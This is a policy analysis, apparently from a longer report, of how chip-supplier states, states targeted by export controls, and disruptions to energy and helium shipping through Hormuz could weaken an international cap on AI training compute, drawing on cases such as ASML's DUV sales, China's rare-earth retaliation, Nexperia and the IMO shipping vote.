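Japan's leverage comes from many products. Its companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV printing, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply them. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for three chip materials bound for South Korea. South Korean factories kept running by using stocks, buying some of the chemicals from Belgium and developing domestic suppliers. Japan dropped the restrictions in March 2023. Because it had kept granting some licences throughout, the effect of a complete cut-off remains unknown.

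Chipmakers also need helium and Chinese rare earths, but the main risks there are blocked shipping routes and retaliation.

All of these governments can stop an export by refusing a licence, and some can do more. In 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company. But no government can make a company's foreign suppliers keep delivering, and without those supplies ASML and TSMC would eventually have nothing to sell.

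### Selling to outsiders and cutting off members

A supplier state could refuse to apply the agreement's controls and keep selling chips to non-members, or it could stop selling to members. Selling to non-members directly puts compute outside the cap. Cutting off members leaves the world with fewer chips, which does little to defeat an agreement to limit training. It would still hurt the members, who would want new chips to run existing models and to make cars, phones and other products. A supplier could therefore threaten to cut them off unless it received money, a council seat or looser rules.

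A single state that controls a chokepoint can cut off the agreement's members on its own. Supplying an outsider that wants to make its own advanced chips is harder, because the outsider needs every input in the supply chain. Suppose the Netherlands agreed to sell it EUV machines, but Germany withheld the mirrors and Japan the chemicals. ASML would soon have no machines to deliver for lack of mirrors, and the buyer could not use the machines it already had without the chemicals. An agreement can therefore survive one supplier's refusal to control machine exports if the states that control another irreplaceable input cooperate.

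Taiwan is the exception because it sells finished chips. TSMC already has its machines, so it could keep making chips for outsiders until it ran short of spare parts, chemicals or memory. Even a few weeks of shipments could matter, since a buyer with ten thousand H100s could exceed the proposed training limit within days.

Taiwan would also be more tempted than the Netherlands to sell to countries outside a cap. Any rich government can use a shipment of finished chips, but only a few companies can use an EUV machine, and nearly all of them are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. If those countries and China joined a cap, the Netherlands would lose very little by refusing to sell to anyone else. Cutting off the members would cost ASML almost all its revenue, so a Dutch threat to do so would be hard to believe.

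Chipmaking equipment is more dangerous than chips in the long run, however. The notes to the treaty draft recommend stricter rules for it because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. A state could join, build its own supply chain with the members' help, and then withdraw. The draft would forbid members to sell chips or equipment to non-parties, so a supplier state that refused to join would lose the imports its own factories need.

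### Europe's defiance over the Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The West European companies supplying its turbines and compressors relied on American designs and parts. Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, and President Reagan responded by banning American companies from supplying the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences.

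West European governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and they objected to American law governing companies on their territory. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to order several companies to ignore the ban. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. The United States retaliated by denying American goods and technology to companies that made deliveries, but the shipments continued. Reagan lifted the ban in November, less than five months after extending it. He said the allies had agreed to work towards tighter joint limits on strategic trade, but France promptly denied being party to any agreement. By 1984 the pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe.

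The West Europeans won largely because they already had the technology. General Electric could no longer ship the turbine rotors it had designed, but the French company Alsthom had a licence and a factory to make them. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany also acted together, so the United States would have had to sustain a trade fight with all four at once. A supplier of chip technology that still needed regular deliveries from the United States would be in a much weaker position.

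### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

A supplier state can also undermine a control that it supports. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted strategic exports to communist countries, and its rules prohibited the sale. Toshiba Machine evaded these rules by describing the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, and it became public in 1987.

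American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. They may have exaggerated the effect, because the submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Japan raised its penalties and hired more export inspectors, but by then the machines had been in a Leningrad shipyard for years.

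Neither government had decided to defy CoCom. Japan had too few officials to check what its exporters told them, so its legal power over Toshiba Machine was of little use. A supplier state in a compute agreement would need inspectors who could tell restricted AI chips from permitted ones and stop the restricted ones before export.

### What the Netherlands and Japan accepted

The Netherlands and Japan have applied most of the chip-tool controls that the United States wanted, but later and more narrowly. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States on further limits. That July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, without naming China as the target. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i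 upwards.

The Dutch rules left out two slightly older models, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States began restricting them on the ground that they contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to obtain licences from two governments, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained formal control of the licences by agreeing to the American restrictions and copying the relevant wording into its own rules. It did much the same for some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

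The Netherlands held back from restricting other DUV machines and servicing, and Chinese companies took advantage, going from about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. Many of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, but SMIC uses some for AI processors. This is probably the clearest recent case in which a supplier state's partial cooperation left more compute outside a control than full cooperation would have.

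The MATCH Act, which US senators introduced in April 2026, is meant to close the gap by covering all immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water. Allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If talks failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment.

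Dutch ministers have openly opposed the bill. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma lobbied Congress and the Commerce Secretary in June and insisted that any new limits be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping the bill. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from 29% in 2025. Its finance chief has warned that a complete ban on servicing machines in China would cut revenue by 14–15%.

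By early December, congressional leaders had cleared the MATCH Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders had softened one provision, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. This was a small gain for the toolmakers, and its value depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants. Japan faces the same deadline as the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does.

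The suppliers' best argument is that controls help China replace their products. According to Bernstein, Chinese toolmakers have won more than 25% of their home market in 2026, compared with less than 10% five years earlier. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since China has long wanted its own toolmakers. But a Chinese chipmaker has more reason to accept a worse local machine if it can't buy a better one from ASML.

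### Taiwan's threat to South Africa

On 23 September 2025 Taiwan threatened South Africa's supply of chips and other goods by announcing that exporters would need prior approval to ship 47 products there. South Africa had been pressing Taiwan since 2023 to move its representative office from Pretoria to Johannesburg, and in July 2025 it formally downgraded and renamed the office.

China replied the next day that its chip exports to South Africa in 2024 were three times Taiwan's, and offered to fill any gap, according to Daily Maverick's *Unforced error* (2025). *Taiwan Hits Back at South Africa With Chip Export Limits* (Chirimuta, 2025) reports that South Africa's foreign ministry pointed out that the country was a major supplier of palladium and related metals that the chip industry needs. By 25 September, officials in Taipei appeared to be reconsidering, and they suspended the restrictions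 after South Africa agreed to formal negotiations.

More than a year later, the talks have produced no breakthrough and the office is still in Pretoria. UA.News' *Taiwan ignores South Africa’s Pretoria office relocation demand* reports that South Africa's foreign minister considers the move non-negotiable. But Taiwan owns the building, and the minister acknowledges that the constitution's protection of property makes it hard to force the office out. Taiwan's threat led to negotiations, but property law may be why the office has stayed.

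Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips gave it limited leverage over a country that mostly needed ordinary chips, which China was ready to sell. A government that wanted ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips would have had no comparable alternative.

### How dependence on the United States weakens suppliers

Suppliers of chip technology also depend on the United States, so they may be less free to refuse to cooperate than their market shares suggest. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, when production is concentrated in a state vulnerable to economic coercion, other states may be able to restrict supply indirectly. One way the United States can do this is through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

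TSMC's behaviour in November 2026 supports this argument. The Commerce Department's new rule required foreign chipmakers to presume that many processors made at 16 nanometres or below were restricted AI chips, unless an approved designer vouched for them. TSMC ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders unless the customers obtained American licences, according to The Standard's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. It also held back shipments to some designers outside China while it checked their compliance, according to a report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed that report. The United States achieved this by regulating TSMC directly, without a new Taiwanese export control.

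A government's support may not be enough to make a company defy the United States. In 2018 the Trump administration restored sanctions on Iran, and the European Union forbade European companies to comply with them. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, still suspended Iranian banks that November. European companies had defied Washington in 1982 because they could finish the Soviet gas pipeline without American help, but SWIFT and its member banks could not operate normally without access to the American financial system.

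ASML's position is closer to SWIFT's than to Alsthom's. It makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and the Dutch government could not secure those parts by ordering it to ignore American law. South Korea's memory makers need American permission to bring advanced tools into their factories in China. Taiwan relies on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. The Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments would find it very difficult to refuse a control that the United States considered vital.

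The United States would find it hard to punish supplier states without hurting its own chip supply. If it cut ASML off from its light-source plant in San Diego, it would also stop the supply of EUV machines to Intel and to TSMC's plants in Arizona. Cutting off TSMC would deprive Nvidia of most of its chips. Fishman argues that each time the United States exploits a chokepoint, other countries gain a stronger reason to reduce their reliance on it. The dependence on the United States that makes ASML comply in 2026 may therefore be weaker a decade later, which matters for an agreement meant to last for decades.

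Supplier states would have less reason to resist a cap led by both the United States and China. ASML now earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, so the Dutch government has a commercial reason to resist US efforts to keep the company's machines out of that country. If China were also enforcing the cap, the Netherlands would have far less to gain by refusing and would face pressure from both powers.

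Taiwan would fear an agreement between the United States and China. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries have a reason to defend them because the world needs their chips, and an agreement that limited demand for those chips or moved production elsewhere would weaken that protection. China, which claims the island, would also have a veto over the agreement's rules. Taiwan could not defy both powers for long, but it could delay inspections, withhold TSMC's records or bargain hard over every plant. The United States would probably have to offer Taiwan a firmer promise of protection, and China would be very reluctant to accept one.

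## Retaliation by states that the controls target or ration

A state that wants advanced chips and can't get them has less to withhold from the chip industry than Taiwan or the Netherlands does, but it may be able to retaliate outside that industry. Retaliation here means harming the states that take part in a control so that they change or drop it, unlike smuggling, which evades the control.

Most of the evidence comes from China, which has retaliated against American chip controls several times since 2023. China would help lead the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, so its record mainly shows what a very large target can achieve. Most of the states that a cap would ration have much less leverage.

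### When retaliation should work

Suppose a government values a control it imposed at *V* dollars, and another state's retaliation costs that government's economy *C* dollars a month. The losses end after *R* months, when companies have found replacements, or earlier if the retaliating state gives up. That state also loses *L* dollars a month in exports, so if repeal of the control would be worth *G* dollars to it, it has no reason to continue beyond *G/L* months. The first government should therefore expect to lose at most *C* times the smaller of *R* and *G/L*, and should repeal the control only if this amount exceeds *V*.

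Suppose a control is worth $15 billion to the government that imposes it, retaliation costs that government $2 billion a month, and replacements take three years. A retaliator that loses $3 billion a month to gain $30 billion can hold out for ten months. The government could then lose up to $20 billion, more than the control is worth, so it should give way. If the retaliator loses $6 billion a month, it can hold out for only five months, and the government should accept the $10 billion loss.

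Real governments can't value a control so exactly, and they may refuse to yield in case doing so invites more demands. They also care about who bears the cost and how soon. Millions of shoppers may barely notice a two-billion-dollar loss spread among them, but if the same loss falls on a few carmakers that have to stop production within weeks, their executives will lobby the minister. A government with several controls can offer to drop the one it values least, so retaliation may succeed without removing the most important controls.

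### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

Manufacturers use rare earths, a group of 17 metals, in the strong magnets that go into car motors, missiles and chip-making machines. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). New refineries take years to build, so Chinese rare earths are a chokepoint, unlike Chinese masks.

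China's earlier attempts with other metals had achieved little. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and two months later the United States tightened its chip controls. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools to China. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The United States kept its restrictions, and traders got some of the metals to American buyers through third countries.

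China's restrictions on rare earths did much more harm. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and for magnets containing them. Chinese officials issued licences slowly, and within two months Ford had closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week and Suzuki had stopped making its Swift in Japan. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China promised faster licences and the United States lifted the software restriction.

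In July the United States also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, after blocking them in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resumption was part of the deal over magnets. His statement is good evidence that China used rare earths to win a concession on AI chips themselves, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it.

The main exchange began on 29 September 2025, when the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The rule extended these restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Previously, a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule applied to listed companies from every country, but many of them were Chinese.

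China announced its own package on 9 October. It added five rare earths to the licensing list, along with processing equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. One of the notices, Announcement 61, applied to goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A $200 million chip-making machine would need a Chinese licence if it contained $200,000 of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would review each export meant for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, which could have given them a say over supplies to ASML and TSMC. According to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025), the package also had an ownership rule much like the American one.

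Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. On 30 October, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. The two governments suspended their newest export controls and kept most of the older ones. The truce also covered tariffs and Chinese purchases of soybeans.

| Measure | After the Busan truce | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
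| China's October 2025 package | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 November 2026 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | Kept | Kept |
| US ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China | Kept | Kept |

Neither government let its controls return when the year ran out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already announced a two-month extension on 24 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The formal American notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), took effect on 9 November. China extended its own suspension the same day and gave no details beyond the new date, according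 to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

Relations were tense when the two governments extended the truce. Bessent had just urged China to "fully and immediately" carry out what it promised in Busan, and American officials complained especially about its record on rare earths. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The truce now expires on 10 January unless the two governments extend it again.

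Retaliation very probably caused the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule. The administration had issued the rule only six weeks earlier, and it presented the suspension as part of the deal with China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) found no substantive official reason for the extension, but noted that it matches the terms of the truce. It is less clear how much China gained, because it also gave up a package of rules that was only a few weeks old. That package was probably too elaborate to draft in the ten days after the Affiliates Rule, so the rule may have prompted China to release the package without being the reason China wrote it. On export controls, the two governments mostly went back to where they had been in September. China kept the April licensing system, which lets its officials slow deliveries again without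 passing a new rule.

The truce did not stop the United States from tightening its other chip controls. A week after both sides extended their suspensions, the United States issued the November 2026 rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed work on the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiates the truce for the United States, so the officials behind the rule knew what China might do. China objected, but on 24 November it still extended its suspension of the gallium ban. Fear of rare-earth shortages may have kept Washington from issuing other controls that the public never heard about, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

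### Nexperia

China also used its exports against the Netherlands in autumn 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use in the hundreds per vehicle. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the American Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have restricted Nexperia too. On 30 September, the day after the rule came out, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's key decisions, saying it wanted to stop Wingtech from moving operations to China. Days later, a Dutch court suspended Wingtech's founder as chief executive. Court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption, although the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

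In early October China banned exports of Nexperia's chips from its plant in Dongguan, where the company packaged about 70% of its output. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers must test a new part before using it, and few had large stocks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico within weeks. China lost little by stopping one plant's exports, but the ban threatened factories in Germany, Japan and North America. Governments there then had reason to press the Dutch for a settlement.

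China began granting exemptions from its export ban after the Busan summit, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, saying talks with the Chinese authorities had gone well. The ban was almost certainly a major reason for this retreat, although the United States had by then also suspended the Affiliates Rule, removing one threat to the company.

But Wingtech has not regained Nexperia. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reported in November 2026 that a Dutch court has stripped Wingtech of control and that Nexperia remains split along national lines. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, alleging that they built a separate Chinese supply chain to compete with it. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* reports that a court in Dongguan has frozen 2.14 billion yuan (about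 $300 million) of assets and that the Chinese operations now run on their own information systems. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that Wingtech has rejected a proposal by Dutch court-appointed managers to leave it the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest.

China's retaliation led a Dutch minister to change a decision, but the minister could not overrule the court. Members of a compute agreement could similarly give decisions on chip licences or inspections to an independent body. A retaliating state would then have to wait for governments to change the law, which a government facing closed car factories might do quickly.

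### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, during its last week in office. The framework is the closest any rule has come to a worldwide system of national chip quotas. It put the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, in a top tier that could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes were in a bottom tier that could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, were in a middle tier with a cap on imports.

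The framework counted chips in units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million units between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 units each. A government could double this limit by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the limit, and companies that met strict security standards could apply for separate allowances of up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

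American and allied cloud companies could get a general approval to build data centres abroad. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

These quotas would have been far too loose for a compute cap. At half their peak rate, 50,000 H100s would reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours. The framework was meant to keep most of the world's computing power in the United States and allied countries, and it let any country with the chips keep training.

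States whose access was rationed objected at once. The European Commission complained that the framework divided the single market, since a company in Germany could buy chips freely and one in Poland could not. Poland and Switzerland protested at being ranked below other US partners. Gulf governments, which planned very large data centres, had more to offer the United States. In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years.

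On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the framework. It argued that the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates announced agreements involving large quantities of American chips.

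The framework's abandonment is weak evidence that retaliation works. Middle-tier states had complained, lobbied or offered money, but none had significantly harmed the United States over the rule. American companies had also attacked it from the start. Nvidia called it misguided, and Microsoft warned that rationed countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. The change of administration was probably the decisive cause. The Biden administration had heard many of the same complaints and gone ahead anyway, but the new president had no attachment to a rule that his predecessor published a week before leaving office. Foreign objections mattered mainly because they supported the companies' claim that the United States would lose customers, while Gulf money gave the new administration a reason to prefer deals with individual countries.

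Some of the rationed states got only temporary relief. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). All five had been in the middle tier. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are mostly exempt, so the rule will mainly burden local companies. The Commerce Department cited the risk that chips would be diverted to China.

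### The shipping-emissions vote

The United States has also used threats to stop an international agreement it opposed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, spent years preparing a Net-Zero Framework to cut greenhouse gases. Ships that missed their fuel targets would pay $100 or $380 for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on how far they fell short. The money would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. In April 2025, 63 states voted to approve the framework, 16 voted against and 24 abstained.

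Four members of Trump's cabinet, including Rubio and Lutnick, then opposed the plan in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, calling it a global carbon tax. Before the adoption meeting in October, the United States threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions for their sailors and sanctions on their officials, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. A Finnish delegate said American lobbying focused on small island states and on the "big flag states" where many ships are registered. On 17 October members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year.

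The voting rules helped the opponents. Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, so if the 106 states that voted for or against postponement had voted on adoption, 36 could have blocked it. States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could also have overturned a decision afterwards by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). That rule gave extra weight to states with large ship registries, such as Liberia, which already opposed the framework. Postponement needed only a simple majority, and a government could vote for it without openly abandoning the plan.

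Delegates disagreed about why the framework was not adopted. Some told Argus Media, in *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025), that "outside pressures" mattered more than the framework's text. But China, India and Kenya also switched from supporting the framework to supporting delay, and China, at least, probably did not do so out of fear of American port fees. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea asked who would get the money and how their countries would cope with more expensive imports. Tristan Smith, a shipping specialist at University College London, called such worries legitimate. His group estimated that the framework could raise transport costs by about 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035.

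The following year gives a rough test of how much the threats mattered. According to Dialogue Earth's *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*, several delegates said American pressure had eased by the spring 2026 talks, and observers thought a slight majority still backed the framework, well short of two-thirds. Liberia, Panama and Argentina proposed a weaker version without payments into the fund.

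The IMO met again in London on 30 November and held no adoption vote. A working group had failed to agree on a text beforehand, and some delegations now argued that the treaty did not allow mandatory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). By 4 December members had approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) says the outline would let companies invest in green shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and that measures would start in 2029 at the earliest. The next talks are due in April 2027.

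American threats probably decided the 2025 vote, since the motion to delay would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it. The threats don't explain the whole failure, because the deadlock continued after the pressure eased. But they gave opponents time, which opponents used to reopen parts of the deal that most states had already accepted.

A state that opposed a compute cap could copy this method if the cap needed a broad vote. It could ignore the United States and China and threaten twenty or thirty smaller governments with little interest in AI. The United States could threaten to close its ports to other countries' ships, but very few other countries have a market large enough to make a similar threat credible.

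### Controls that survived, and the H200

China's retaliation has not changed most American chip controls. The restrictions on advanced chips and chip-making tools that began in October 2022 remain the basis of American policy, and the Entity List is still in force. After the Busan truce, Trump said that Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips, would stay off the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The United States values these controls highly, and China has not been willing to test a complete and lasting cut-off of rare earths, which would hurt its own exporters and speed up the building of refineries elsewhere.

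The largest relaxation since then concerns the H200, which is several times as powerful for AI training as the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, including the H200 but not Blackwell. Exporters had to show that American buyers had enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and limit total shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

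China's power over rare earths may have made the administration more willing to relax the rules, because Trump wanted the truce to last. But there are other good explanations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that blocking sales gave the Chinese market to Huawei, and some of Trump's advisers wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American chips. The US government also stood to collect a quarter of the revenue from the sales.

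China's behaviour makes retaliation a less convincing explanation for the H200 decision. By the time of the Busan truce, the Chinese government had told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, and in January 2026 press reports described customs officials turning H200s away. If China had used rare earths mainly to get these chips, it would have been strange to discourage companies from buying them. It may have wanted the right to buy them while preserving demand for its own chipmakers' products. Even so, the H200 decision is poor evidence that retaliation forces a retreat. The H20 deal of July 2025 is better evidence because Lutnick openly linked it to magnets.

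### If China is a founding member

A cap led jointly by the United States and China would no longer target China, the state most able to retaliate. China could even use rare earths to enforce the cap, for instance by refusing to supply magnets to a country that was building unmonitored data centres. A country outside the cap would have no great power to side with and would find it harder to replace supplies that both the United States and China had cut off.

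Rationed states could retaliate, but many would mostly hurt themselves. Indonesia mines more than half the world's nickel, which steelmakers and battery makers need. If it stopped exports in protest at a cap on its compute, it would hit China first, because Chinese companies own most of the refining capacity in Indonesia. But Indonesia would lose a large part of its export income within weeks, and it has far smaller reserves than China to cover the loss. The European Union is better placed, since American and Chinese companies both depend on its market and a 2023 law lets it restrict trade in response to economic coercion. Most of its members would have to agree first.

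The United States and China could also retaliate against each other while both remain in the agreement. If American inspectors accused a Chinese data centre of exceeding the limit, China could slow its rare-earth licences until the inspectors dropped the complaint. The United States could likewise withhold parts for chip-making machines. Fear of retaliation might make both governments more careful to comply, but it might also make them reluctant to report violations. In November they extended their truce by only two months. A cap meant to last for decades would need a way to settle such disputes without putting each country's supplies at risk.

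## Energy supplies and shipping routes

A state can threaten chip production by withholding fuel or gases that it sells, or by attacking ships that carry other countries' supplies. Chip factories need steady electricity day and night, and Taiwan and South Korea import nearly all their oil and gas by sea. Iran makes no advanced chips and sells chip factories nothing essential, but in 2026 it put production in both economies at risk because much of their fuel and most of their helium came through the Strait of Hormuz, along Iran's coast.

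### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Before the war it carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. The crisis began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor's *Oman, Iran discuss safeguarding maritime corridors, as attacks in Hormuz increase* (2026). Iran responded by forbidding passage and attacking merchant ships.

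The strait has partly reopened more than once since then. Iran declared it "completely open" on 17 April, but ships could use only a route through Iranian waters under Iranian supervision, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Announces "Opening" of Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Saudi, Qatari and Emirati cargoes began moving again after Iran and the United States signed an agreement in June, according to World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026). Renewed fighting cut traffic sharply later that month, and the agreement collapsed in July. On 1 December the strait was still severely restricted, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*, and 17 tankers had been struck there since early November.

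Estimates of how many ships get through Hormuz vary widely. A tracking site cited by IBTimes Australia counted about five crossings a day in late November, or 6% of normal, but it counts only ships that broadcast their position. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports a British maritime agency's count of 308 crossings in one week of November, about 65% below the pre-war level. That count includes crossings the agency could not verify, made with American help and with transponders off. Gulf oil exports have recovered further than shipping, partly because some oil can leave by pipeline. In October, they were 26% below their pre-war level.

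### The helium shortage

Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas at Ras Laffan, the world's largest LNG plant. Chipmakers blow helium over the back of a silicon wafer during etching to carry heat away quickly and keep the temperature even, and they have no practical substitute for it.

Qatar stopped production at its Ras Laffan complex on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks, according to the Associated Press report *Iran war halts Qatar helium output, threatening global tech supply chains* (WTOP News, 2026). Two days later it declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from supplying customers. More strikes later that month caused "extensive" damage, and the state gas company cut its annual helium exports by 14%. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports a Qatari estimate that fully restoring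 the complex will take at least three years.

The 14% cut is only about 4% of world supply. Most of the loss has come from the wider shutdown and the danger to ships, so if the strait became safe, much of Qatar's helium could probably return before the repairs are complete.

South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Taiwan relied on Qatar even more. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier. During those four years, Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused shortages of helium and neon, and South Korea set out to find more suppliers. Taiwan's figures suggest that buyers do not stay diversified for long after a shortage.

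Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, warned on 4 March that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move their refrigerated equipment and requalify suppliers, which could take months. His warning was about distributors, but the headline presented it as a deadline for the whole chip supply chain. At the end of March, Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* described chip factories as "weeks away from feeling it".

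Chipmakers were less worried. SK Hynix said it had enough stock and several suppliers, and TSMC expected no notable effect. AsianInvestor's *Market Views* suggested in March that large stocks, recycling and other sources might limit the effect on the industry.

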